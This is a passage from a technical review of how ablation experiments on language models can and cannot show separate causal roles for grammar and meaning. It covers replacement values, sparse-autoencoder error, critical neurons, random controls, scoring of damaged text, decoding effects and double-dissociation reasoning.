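Roll and colleagues' check has a similar limitation. They replaced weights in one model with the average weight of the whole matrix, but the replacement values had only 0.2% of the overall size of the original weights, so the result was bound to resemble zero ablation. They also tried row and column averages, which were larger but still small. With these, the difference between attention and feed-forward lesions matched the zero-ablation pattern much less closely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.4 compared with 0.81 for the whole-matrix average. Even a typical weight would not keep a unit at its typical activation, because the activation depends on how the weights combine with the input.

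The choice of replacement can also determine whether an ablation shows a selective effect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares heads thought to serve reasoning with another group of heads. Mean ablation of either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so it barely distinguished them. A head's average output may itself be useful, so this result does not show that zero ablation was wrong. But a researcher who uses only zero ablation cannot tell whether a difference comes from the information the heads carry or from their average output.

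### The error that a sparse autoencoder adds

Ablating SAE features can damage the model in another way. Some experiments replace the original activations x with the SAE's reconstruction, then set the chosen features to zero. The replacement discards whatever the SAE failed to capture, so the text can change before any feature is removed. Subtracting the chosen features from x instead preserves what the SAE missed.

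Suppose an intact model scores 90 on grammar, the model running on the SAE's reconstruction scores 84, and the same model without its "syntactic" features scores 80. Compared with the intact model, the features seem to account for 10 points. The proper baseline is the model running on the reconstruction, and removing the features lowers that score by 4 points. Any random control also has to run through the SAE.

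This baseline is needed even when the reconstruction is good. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained SAEs that captured at least 95% of the variance in the activations at every layer they studied. The SAE features predicted people's brain activity almost as well as the original activations did (a correlation of 0.304, compared with 0.310). But a small set of grammatical features might account for only 1% of the variance, so losing up to 5% in the reconstruction could easily do more harm than the ablation. The reconstruction may also lose information that is irrelevant to predicting brain activity but matters for choosing the next word.

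Subtracting the chosen features from x avoids this problem, but then intact grammar after the ablation could mean either that those features do not matter or that the SAE missed the ones that do.

### Collapse after the loss of a few neurons

Removing some neurons destroys a model's output. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting with the top-ranked neuron, they set neurons to zero cumulatively, one at a time, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that guesses evenly among 100 tokens has a perplexity of 100.

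Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely impair every model. Zeroing 3 neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B, which has 1.1 billion neurons, and from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. With 7 neurons zeroed, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about the capital of France with a row of backslashes. Qwen2.5-72B produced a mixture of Chinese characters, brackets and fragments of code. These two models and a third model of similar size scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

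The collapse is also sudden. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing any three of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

Such output is model scramble, so a grammar score of zero is not specific evidence about grammar. Qin and colleagues say a model's predictions depend on local patterns, syntactic understanding and semantic coherence, but perplexity measures only their combined effect. Gemma-7B's perplexity of 6 × 10²¹ also suggests that lost information was not the main problem. A model with no information about the text could still guess evenly across its vocabulary, which would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, a few hundred thousand at most. The damaged model's far higher perplexity means it was confidently wrong, as we would expect from severe spoofing.

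The "syntactic" units removed in an ablation test may include the critical neurons. Grammar would then collapse, and a random control would probably not reveal why. A random 1% of a model's neurons includes three particular neurons about once in a million draws (0.01³), but a rule that favours strongly responding neurons might select all three. One safeguard is to find the critical neurons first, leave them intact and ablate the rest of the set. If the model then writes readable text with broken grammar, the loss of the critical neurons cannot explain the result.

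### Matched random controls

Ablating an equal number of random units, the usual control, does much more harm as the number of units grows. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed 0.5% of units, grammatical accuracy fell by 5.3 points for the selected units and 1.0 for random ones. At 5%, it fell by 15.2 and 12.7 points, so the larger ablation caused a larger but much less selective deficit.

Units differ greatly in how active they are, so suppressing equal numbers of targeted and random units may not be a fair comparison. Ten features that respond to every other word probably account for much more of a model's activity than ten that respond to one word in a thousand. A control matched by variance adds random features until their total variance equals that of the targeted set.

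Even with equal variance, one set may matter more to the model's predictions than the other. Roll and colleagues therefore also matched lesions by overall damage. They paired each feed-forward lesion with an attention lesion that changed the model's next-token probabilities, and its internal state at the last token, by about the same amount. Across 96 pairs in two models, the lesions in a pair still had different symptoms, with a median distance of 27 percentage points between their symptom profiles (the square root of the summed squared differences in symptom rates).

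However, any two lesions will differ by chance, especially when each is tested on only 20 prompts. In a separate check on 10 symptoms, Roll and colleagues lesioned the same component repeatedly with different random masks. The resulting profiles were 13.5 points apart on average, compared with 17.3 points for lesions of attention and feed-forward components. So most of the distance between two profiles can come from which weights the mask happened to remove. Matching by damage works best with several random masks for each lesion.

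The study by Guo and colleagues shows why it matters which set a control is matched to. They had GPT-4 sort the SAE features of GPT-2 XL into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two human annotators checked a sample. They then used the features to predict brain scans of eight people listening to stories. They ablated a group of features by replacing its values with averages, then measured the change in r², the share of variation in brain activity that the features predicted.

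| Features removed | Change in r² |
|---|---|
| Semantic | −0.14 |
| Syntactic | −0.02 |
| Random, matched by number | −0.05 |
| Random, matched by variance | −0.06 |

Removing the semantic features did more harm than removing either random set, which suggests that the effect did not come only from the number or variance of the features removed. But the outcome was predicted brain activity, not text, so the experiment does not show what GPT-2 XL would write without these features.

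Suppressing the syntactic features did less harm than suppressing the random sets, but this doesn't show that the syntactic features matter less. Guo and colleagues matched both random sets to the semantic features, so we would expect suppressing the syntactic set to do less harm anyway if it was smaller or less active. The brain scans may also have put the syntactic features at a disadvantage. Each scan covered two seconds, and Guo and colleagues averaged the model's activity over the same period, which would blur features that respond only to single words.

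The size of the semantic effect is puzzling too, because all the features together had an r² of only 0.092, and a squared correlation cannot fall by more than its starting value. Perhaps the measure could go below zero when the predictions were worse than a constant guess, which can happen when a formula fitted to intact features is applied to ablated ones. When Guo and colleagues refitted the formula without the semantic features, the correlation fell from 0.304 to 0.194, a loss of about 0.055 in r². Comparing the random sets with this smaller figure would require the same refitting for them.

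## Scoring damaged text for grammar and for meaning

Premise 3 is that one score measures grammar and the other measures meaning. Researchers can measure a model's preferences by comparing the probabilities it assigns to finished sentences. They can also let the model write and score the text. The two methods can give different results. *Child-directed speech facilitates production* (2026) compared Llama models trained on speech addressed to children with Llama models trained on web pages. The web-trained models did well on minimal pairs, but the child-speech models began to write grammatical completions much earlier in training. An ablation might likewise damage a model's writing but leave its preferences mostly intact.

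### Preferences between given sentences

On a minimal pair from BLiMP, the score is a difference between two log probabilities:

margin = log P(good) − log P(bad)

where log P of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, give the pair "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The table shows invented probabilities for an intact model and two damaged ones.

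| | Intact | Weakened agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this" after "Victoria finds" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "these" after "Victoria finds" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "book" after "this" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "book" after "these" | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Margin (natural log) | 6.9 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

All three models pass the item, so accuracy alone would not show the damage. The last model passes only because "this" is twice as probable as "these". On the reverse item, "these books" against "this books", the same difference would give it a margin of −0.7, so it would fail. On a set with equal numbers of both items it would score 50%, which is the right score for a model that has lost agreement. Reporting the average margin as well as accuracy would also show the damage to the weakened model, although an ablation that makes every prediction less confident shrinks margins too.

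*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) is a common choice for scoring meaning. It pairs two contexts with two target sentences. In an invented item, the contexts are "Leo always helps Mia" and "Leo always cheats Mia", and the targets are "Leo is Mia's friend" and "Leo is Mia's enemy". Each target should be more probable after the context it fits. The comparison changes only the context, so the frequency of the target's words cancels out.

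EWoK tests knowledge of the world, which is only part of meaning. Its items also require the model to carry information from one sentence to the next, whereas most BLiMP items are single short sentences. If an ablation disabled attention heads that attend to distant tokens, EWoK accuracy could fall without a drop in BLiMP accuracy. This would look like a semantic deficit even if the model had lost no world knowledge.

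### What a sentence's probability reflects

People often object that a probability cannot measure grammar, since a sentence may be improbable for many reasons. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work out when the objection applies. In their model, a speaker picks a message m with probability P(m) and then puts it into words, making each error with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors at each step, then for a sentence and a version of it with one error,

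P(good) ≈ P(m)(1 − ε)

P(bad) ≈ P(m)(1 − ε)ε / K

The margin is therefore about log(K/ε), which doesn't depend on the message. This holds only if both sentences convey the same message. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. An ablation that erased the model's knowledge that the Earth has one moon might improve the model's score on this comparison without changing its grammar.

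Word frequency also mostly cancels out. White and Arase regenerated all 67 of BLiMP's sets with common, rare and very rare words, and tested seven base models. From the most common words to the rarest, log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy on morphology, which includes agreement, rose slightly, while the clearest declines were in contrasts that depend on facts about particular words. For example, English allows "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" but not "Andrea isn't responded by Irene", and a model can't tell from sentence structure alone which verbs allow the passive. An ablation that weakened a model's knowledge of individual words could therefore lower its BLiMP score without reducing its accuracy on agreement.

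Another weakness of BLiMP is that its templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings, as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out. The implausibility is partly an advantage here, because a model can't use meaning to identify the grammatical sentence. The lack of variety is a more serious problem, because a model may pass by relying on a narrow pattern that would be of little use in writing.

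Probability is a much weaker measure of grammar when a sentence has no matched partner for comparison. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. They then pooled the sentences and measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Text written by a damaged model has no matched partner, so its probability under another model is a poor measure of its grammar.

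A model's internal activations may provide a better measure of grammaticality than probability does. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. For each of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations at the last token, to tell the originals from the copies. On three English tests of acceptability, the probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than probability did. It did worse than probability on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible, as we would hope of a grammar measure. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47).

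The probe's advantage over probability was mainly in judging individual sentences. When Wang and colleagues applied the English-trained probe for Gemma-2-9B to Dutch, its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for probability, but on minimal pairs probability was still slightly ahead, with 86% correct against 84%. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found a similar signal in 25 models with an even simpler probe, the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Plausibility, truth and other sentence properties could not fully explain the signal.

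A probe of this kind could grade free text if the text were run through a second, intact model. Probing the damaged model would be a mistake, because the ablation changes the activations that the probe uses. Even a good result would be weak evidence that the damaged model can write grammatical sentences, because its activations might still indicate whether a sentence is grammatical after it has lost that ability. Wang and colleagues could detect grammaticality fairly well from only about ten selected neurons, and random sets of neurons also carried some of the signal.

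### Measures of free text

Errors in free text may also differ from those in minimal pairs. BLiMP mostly contrasts a right form with a wrong one. In a seminar talk, Fourtassi (2026) reported that at least 40% of the errors in children's ungrammatical utterances are omissions of a required element, and noted that BLiMP does not target this pattern of errors. A researcher has to examine a damaged model's writing to find out whether it drops articles and verb endings.

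Each of the usual measures gives misleading scores on some kind of text. The examples below are invented continuations of "My grandmother kept bees because".

| Measure | What it computes | Misleading text | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Depth and completeness of the sentence structure | "it is what it is. It is what it is. It is what it is." | Every sentence has a complete structure |
| Error detector | Grammatical errors per 100 words | "yes. Yes. Yes. Yes." | There is almost nothing to get wrong |
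| Acceptability classifier | Probability that a sentence is acceptable | "of the honey, mostly." | A good continuation that isn't a full sentence |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | Closeness of the text's vector to that of the intact model's text | "bees honey hive winter flowers garden" | A word list keeps the topic |
| Topic or fact retention | Share of key words or facts that survive | "the honey kept her in the winter hives." | The key words survive but the roles are wrong |
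| Language-model judge | Ratings against written instructions | "honey she like, hive the winter little care need." | Bad grammar may lower the rating for meaning too |

Some of these failures can together produce a false double dissociation. Suppose one ablation makes the model loop on "It is what it is" and another makes it list words about bees. The first text gets a high grammar score and a low meaning score, and the second gets the reverse. Both results are closer to general damage to the model than to the loss of one ability. A limit on repeated phrases and a minimum sentence length would catch most such cases, if the researcher sets them before looking at the results.

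Embedding similarity needs particular care because it is so convenient. Hu and colleagues use it to approximate how much paired messages differ, which is reasonable when the sentences share most of their words. It is much more likely to fail on damaged text. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that selected lesions by how closely the model's answers resembled patients' speech, measured by shared words and embeddings. Human experts classed the resulting texts as model scrambles.

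Researchers can check their scorers on text they damaged themselves. Shuffling the words of the intact model's output should lower the grammar score much more than the topic score, while swapping its nouns for unrelated ones should mainly lower the topic score. Researchers should also test both kinds of damage together. In *Interactions Between Syntax and Semantics in Language Models*, Bau (2022) combined syntactic and semantic corruptions of sentences and found that semantic corruptions interacted more with syntactic ones than with other semantic ones. If the scorer is a language model, how much a nonsensical word changes its score may therefore depend on whether the grammar around that word is intact.

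### The Text Aphasia Battery

Clinical tests for aphasia offer a finer set of categories than two overall scores. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, adapted one for models that only read and write text. It has four subtests with five items each:

- **Connected text:** The model answers open questions such as "Tell me about your first job" in three to five sentences.
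- **Word comprehension:** It picks one of six words, for example the animal with a mane.
- **Sentence comprehension:** It answers yes-or-no questions such as "Are babies watched by babysitters?"
- **Repetition:** It copies words and sentences exactly.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each symptom as present or absent in the text, using a definition and an example. The original battery has 19 symptoms. In their later lesion study, Roll and colleagues list 21 in five groups (semantic, syntactic, fluency, phonological and other), but leave out those about pauses when they compare models with people, because pauses are hard to detect in text. The syntactic symptoms include missing function words and missing word endings, and the semantic ones include wrong words and unclear meaning. Marking symptoms separately suits an ablation test better than a single rating for grammar, because a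 reader can see which errors produced the score.

The short-answer subtests are less specific than their names suggest. "Do you cut the grass with an axe?" is scored as sentence comprehension, but it also tests knowledge of tools. A model that ignored word order could answer yes to the question about babysitters, because babies, babysitters and watching go together. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get three of the five items right. A perfect paraphrase would fail the repetition subtest.

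To validate the automatic scoring, Roll and colleagues collected 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from lesioned models, and had five speech-language pathologists mark the symptoms. Only 82 of the texts had more than one rater, so the evidence on agreement comes from those. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

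Correcting for chance agreement matters for rare symptoms. If two raters each mark a symptom in 10% of texts at random, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 87% of texts, κ is only 0.05/0.18, or about 0.28.

Gemini agreed with the experts roughly as well as the experts agreed with each other. Weighted by how often each symptom occurred, κ was 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority verdict and 0.286 between experts. An unweighted average over symptoms gives 0.794 for Gemini and 0.061 for the experts, mainly because the calculation gives Gemini perfect agreement on symptoms that never occur. Roll and colleagues rightly prefer the weighted figures and call both relatively low.

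Gemini's marks are about as reliable as an expert's, and neither is reliable for a single symptom in a single text. Averages over thousands of texts can still be informative if the errors are random, but they mislead if the scorer makes different errors on different kinds of damage, for instance by marking every loop as unclear meaning. In the lesion study, the broad contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions held when the scorer changed, but the results for individual symptoms did not. Showing that a lesion caused missing function words in particular would require human raters, or at least a direct count of those words.

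### Scorers that can recognise scramble

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reports higher agreement on a coarser task. Models steered towards aphasic speech produced the answers, and experts gave each answer one of five labels: normal speech; conduction or anomic aphasia, two milder types that are hard to tell apart in free speech; Broca's aphasia, in which the grammar is broken; Wernicke's aphasia; or model scramble. The automatic labels came from a classifier, trained on transcripts of people with and without aphasia and on examples of scramble, and from a language-model judge. The table's first column covers answers labelled only as aphasic or not, and the second covers answers with all five labels available.

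| Agreement | Aphasic or not | Five labels | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 88% (κ = 0.75) | 76% (κ = 0.68) | 80% (κ = 0.76) |
| Classifier and either expert | 73% | 62% | 65% |
| Language-model judge and either expert | 64% | 51% | 55% |

An automatic label counted as correct if it matched either expert, which gave the classifier and the judge two chances to be right whenever the experts disagreed. So the true gap between automatic and human scoring is probably wider than the one between 65% and 80%. The classifier agreed with experts more often, on 90% of answers, when it labelled lesioned models' answers to the two prompts it was trained on, but its own scores had guided the choice of those lesions.

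The classifier must assign every text to a class, so it needs one for scrambled model output. Without that class, it could label a string of brackets and broken words as Broca's aphasia, and the search would keep lesions that wreck the model. The training data therefore included 259 scrambled outputs from two lesioned models.

The extra class helps, but scrambles remain hard to recognise. Of the 77 steered answers that experts identified as scrambles, the classifier labelled 51 correctly and the judge only 23. This is a serious problem for studies that rely on a language-model judge alone, because scramble is the outcome they most need to rule out. A rubric with one scale for grammar and another for meaning has the same flaw as a classifier with only human categories, since the judge must give two scores even to ") ) the the the". Judges need to be able to mark a text as unscorable, and a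 study should report how often they do so.

### Effects of the decoding method

The text also depends on how the researchers choose each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, makes results repeatable but also causes loops. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a model often assigns a third occurrence an even higher probability, and greedy decoding never picks a less likely token that would end the loop. In the October 2026 study, the base models (those without training to follow instructions) looped under plain greedy decoding even without ablation. A lesion study that uses this method needs the intact model's rate of looping as its baseline.

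That study used a repetition penalty of 1.25 to prevent loops. Such a penalty usually divides the positive scores of tokens already in the text by a fixed number. If a damaged model scores "the" at 5.0 and "honey" at 4.5 as the next token, and only "the" has appeared before, the penalty cuts the score of "the" to 4.0 and the model writes "honey" instead. In an intact model the scores might be 9.0 and 4.5, so "the" would still score higher after the penalty. Grammatical text constantly repeats words like "the" and "of", so the penalty could turn a mild loss of confidence into missing function words, which look like a grammatical deficit.

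Roll and colleagues used greedy decoding without a penalty and let the models write up to 80 tokens. They also checked some lesions of one model with random sampling and a penalty of 1.2, and the symptom profiles of the feed-forward lesions stayed similar. This is reassuring about those lesions, but the check changed both settings at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of sampling from that of the penalty.

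Errors also accumulate, because each token the damaged model writes becomes part of its input. If it has a 5% chance of a first error at each token, it writes 20 tokens without an error 36% of the time, and 80 tokens only 2% of the time. After the first error, it is continuing ungrammatical text, and even an intact model tends to continue such text in the same style. One early slip in word order can therefore produce a paragraph of word salad. Similarly, a single wrong noun can take the rest of a story off topic.

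Two comparisons would show how much of a deficit comes from this feedback. Researchers can measure the damaged model's next-token predictions on correct text written by someone else, where its own errors cannot build up. They can also have the intact model continue the damaged model's first sentence. If the intact model's text deteriorates too, the ablation directly caused only some of the errors in the damaged model's later sentences.

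### A positive control

Testing grammar and meaning separately is useful only if the two scores can change independently. To check whether they can, a researcher needs a model known to have one ability without the other. Winston and Kolter (2026) built one in *Learning syntax without semantics*. They replaced the content words in a corpus of 10 million words so that the sentences stayed grammatical but stopped making sense, like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". They trained small 12-layer models on this nonsense and otherwise identical models on the original text.

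The nonsense-trained models performed about as well as the ordinary ones on BLiMP and on SyntaxGym, another test of grammar, but scored at chance on EWoK. Winston and Kolter also wrote items that paired a grammatical but implausible sentence with a plausible but ungrammatical one. The nonsense-trained models preferred the grammatical sentence, while the ordinary models preferred the plausible one. This result is perhaps more convincing than the EWoK scores, because small models trained on so little text often do only slightly better than chance on EWoK anyway.

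So a model can do well on BLiMP without the knowledge that EWoK requires. If an ablation lowers both scores, we cannot dismiss the result by saying that the tests measure the same thing. But nobody has shown the reverse, that these models can stay accurate on EWoK after losing grammar. They might not, since a model has to work out who did what in the context before it can judge the target. The nonsense also kept its grammatical words and endings, so the models could still learn what "not" and the plural mean.

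The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model keeps grammar and meaning in separate units. The nonsense-trained models couldn't learn what is plausible, whereas an ordinary model learns grammar and plausibility from the same sentences and may use the same neurons for both. The conflict items suggest that it may also rely on plausibility to pass some grammar items. If so, removing its world knowledge could lower its BLiMP score, even though a model that never had such knowledge scores well.

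## What a selective deficit shows about causal roles

Premise 4 is that a selective fall in one score shows that the suppressed units have a distinct causal role. Suppose the first three premises hold, and an ablation lowers a model's grammar score from 90 to 50 and its meaning score from 90 to 85. We have learned only that this model's output depended on those units, for these prompts and with this replacement value. It is a much larger claim that the units serve grammar and not meaning.

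### Dependence, necessity, sufficiency and function

Suppose an attention head carries the plural of "keys" forward to the verb in "The keys on the cabinet are". If ablating the head makes the model write "is", the choice of verb depended on that head. But this doesn't show that the head is necessary for agreement, because the model might still get the verb right in shorter sentences, or in the same sentence if the head's output were replaced with a different value. A head can also contribute to agreement even when ablating it changes nothing, because other heads make up for the loss.

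Units can also be necessary without being sufficient. Hanna and colleagues point out that an ordinary ablation does not show whether researchers have found all the relevant units. Researchers who look for circuits rely on the complementary test, which keeps the chosen units and ablates everything else. For example, ablating 50 of a model's 1,000 units might lower its accuracy on agreement from 90% to 55%. If the model still scores 85% with only those 50 intact, they are nearly sufficient, but if it scores 52%, they are part of a larger mechanism.

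A test of sufficiency replaces most of the model, so the replacement values matter even more than usual. If the other 950 units get their values from the paired prompt "The key on the cabinet", they still carry everything the two prompts have in common, including that a verb is likely to come next. The 50 units would then be sufficient to choose between "is" and "are", but not to write a sentence.

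Even units that are necessary and sufficient for a task may have a more general function. The head in the example copies information from an earlier word to a later one. If it also copied the name of the person who owned the keys, it would be better described as a copying head, and agreement would be only one of its uses. An agreement test alone could not reveal this, no matter how large the deficit.

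### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same gap between a patient's deficit and the function of the damaged region. A patient with Broca's aphasia whose grammar is broken but who still makes sense shows a single dissociation, in which one ability suffers much more than another. A second patient with the opposite pattern, as in Wernicke's aphasia, completes a double dissociation. (Real patients are less tidy, and Roll and colleagues warn that these diagnostic labels can hide large differences between people.)

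According to Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010), the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955. Teuber's definition requires two patients with damage in different places. One performs normally on task I but poorly on task II, and the other shows the reverse. Teuber thought a single dissociation was too weak. If damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, sight may simply be more vulnerable to that damage.

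Davies also describes the experiments on rats that made Teuber cautious. Karl Lashley had reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze. Rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore show a clear single dissociation, although no region of its cortex was reserved for complex mazes.

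In a language model, grammar and meaning might likewise both rely on a shared resource, such as the heads that carry information between words, with grammar needing more of it. The invented scores below show why a second ablation helps.

| Model | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 90 |
| Ablation A | 50 | 85 |
| Ablation B | 85 | 55 |

A shared resource could not easily explain the results of both ablations, though it could explain those of ablation A alone. If ablation B had removed more of the resource than ablation A, grammar should have fallen below 50, and if it had removed less, meaning should have stayed above 85.

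This argument compares the ablations on the same test, down each column. Comparing the two scores within a row can lead to an error known as a resource artefact, which Bullinaria (2005) describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Suppose a light ablation gives 60 for grammar and 80 for meaning, and a heavy one gives 40 and 25. Grammar has the lower score after the light ablation and meaning has the lower score after the heavy one, so the deficits seem to cross. But the heavy ablation is worse on both tests, which is what we would expect if both abilities used one resource and meaning held up well until most of that resource was gone.

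### Ceilings and the test of the difference

An ablation that damages both abilities equally can still produce a single dissociation if one test is easier than the other. Suppose the intact model assigns the right sentence a higher log probability than the wrong one, by a margin of 8 on every meaning item and 1 on every grammar item. An ablation then lowers every margin by 2. Accuracy stays at 100% on the meaning items, where the margin is now 6, but falls from 100% to zero on the grammar items, where the margin is now −1.

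Topic scores for free text are especially prone to this, because a few words about bees may be enough for a high score. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting margins and by choosing grammar and meaning items on which the intact model is about equally accurate but well short of perfect. A cross-over gives further protection, as in the table, where the model does worse on grammar after ablation A than after B, and worse on meaning after B than after A. Harder or easier items would change the size of those gaps but not their direction, as long as no score reaches its maximum or minimum.

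Researchers also have to test whether the two losses differ from each other. It isn't enough that grammar scores fell significantly and meaning scores did not. Suppose grammar scores fell by 6 points and meaning scores by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. The fall in grammar is 2.4 standard errors, which usually counts as significant, and the fall in meaning is 1.6, which does not. But the difference between them is only 2 points, and if the errors are independent, its standard error is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. These results are almost no evidence that the ablation was selective.

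For two ablations, the relevant quantity is the interaction:

I = [(G₀ − G_A) − (M₀ − M_A)] − [(G₀ − G_B) − (M₀ − M_B)]

Here G and M are the grammar and meaning scores, and the subscripts stand for the intact model and the two ablations. The scores in the table give (40 − 5) − (5 − 35) = 65. But a resource artefact can also produce a large interaction. For example, if the intact model scores 90 on both tests, the light and heavy ablations give (30 − 10) − (50 − 65) = 35. To claim a cross-over, we therefore also need to show separately that ablation A is reliably worse on grammar and that ablation B is reliably worse on meaning.

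### Crossed deficits in networks without modules

Research in the 1990s on small neural networks gave good reasons not to conclude from a real cross-over that the model has two modules, meaning separate parts that each serve one ability.

To study deep dyslexia, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network in 1991 to turn written words into meanings. People with this reading disorder make errors of meaning (reading "river" as "ocean") and visual errors (reading "scandal" as "sandals"). Damage to one place in the network produced both kinds of error, so the mixture did not require two separate injuries.

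*Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) reports crossed deficits in a network trained to read 40 words, half concrete, such as "rope", and half abstract, such as "role". Activity passed from units for letters, through ten intermediate units, to units for features of meaning, and a second network turned the meaning into a pronunciation. The meaning units also exchanged activity with a group of clean-up units, which pushed a rough pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. Once the trained network read every word correctly, Plaut and Shallice removed random connections, repeating this 50 times for each location and severity of damage, and averaged the results.

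| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The two kinds of damage produce opposite deficits, yet the network has no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Every word uses both pathways, but the two kinds of word rely on them to different degrees. Concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average, compared with 4.7 for abstract words, so they drove the clean-up units more strongly. When the direct pathway was damaged, the clean-up units could often repair the meaning of a concrete word. When most of the connections to the clean-up units were gone, concrete words lost that support, while the direct pathway alone was enough for many abstract words.

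Language models could easily have a similar arrangement. Agreement might rely somewhat more on attention heads, and the choice of sensible nouns somewhat more on feed-forward neurons, even though each ability uses both components. Ablating each group separately would then produce a double dissociation. It would be fair to conclude that grammar depends more on these heads than word choice does, but not that the heads are the grammar module.

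Even damage to the same place can produce opposite deficits. Plaut found this in 1995, according to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024). Damage to either pathway had the expected effect on average, but some random lesions had the opposite effect. Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units, using 100 damaged copies at each severity. Removing connections between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every severity some copies were worse on concrete words. Removing connections among the meaning units impaired concrete words more in all but a few borderline copies.

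Malharin and colleagues count the opposite cases as a double dissociation, reasoning that one patient of each kind has traditionally been enough. This seems to give the traditional rule too much weight. If 100 random lesions produce a modest average difference, a few will show the opposite pattern by chance, so averages over repeated lesions are much better evidence than two striking examples.

Crossed deficits can also arise without damage to a finished network. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form past tenses, and it learned regular verbs and exceptions perfectly. When 80% of its connections were missing from the start of training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. In another version, the regular ending was missing from 60% of the training examples where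 it belonged, as if a child had failed to hear it. That network got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. These opposite deficits came from different training conditions, and neither version had lost a module.

### What the defenders of double dissociation reply

Bullinaria argues that much of this dispute is about the word "module". In Plaut and Shallice's network, each of the two damaged places contributed more to one kind of word than to the other, so opposite deficits are to be expected. Someone who calls any such place a module can accept the results and keep the inference. That is fair, but this definition makes the conclusion much weaker, because such a module may serve every task the network performs.

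Bullinaria also shows that very small networks give misleading results. When a network has few units, some contribute so much that each acts almost like a module, and removing one can selectively impair either of the two abilities being tested. Several early double dissociations of this kind disappeared in larger networks. Modern language models are much larger, but they have a few critical neurons whose loss ruins their output, which suggests that size does not fully protect against this problem.

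Large networks in which every unit contributes a little can still produce a cross-over. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones. Regular items are easier to learn and more resistant to damage, but so are frequent items. When the irregular items occurred about 30 times as often, the two advantages roughly balanced. Whether performance then fell more on regular or irregular items depended on how much of the network the lesion removed and whether it removed whole units or single connections, and some combinations gave a full cross-over.

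This required careful balancing, as Bullinaria acknowledges, but natural language has a similar imbalance. Irregular verbs such as "be" and "have" are among the most common in English. Grammar tests also tend to depend on frequent words, such as "is" and "these", while tests of meaning depend on rarer nouns and verbs. An ablation that damaged knowledge of rare words might therefore look like a selective loss of semantics. Comparing a zero ablation of heads with a mean ablation of neurons would add the other confound, because the two methods do different kinds of damage. It is safer to use one method for both sets of units and to match word frequency across the tests.

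Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, raises an objection that does not depend on any particular network. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. This double dissociation is extreme, but people digest both foods with almost all the same machinery, and a small chemical difference produces the contrast. Similarly, a few neurons near the end of a language model might do nothing except raise the probability of plural verbs. Ablating them would harm agreement alone, even if grammar and meaning shared everything before that point. A large, selective deficit therefore doesn't show how much of the model the two abilities share.

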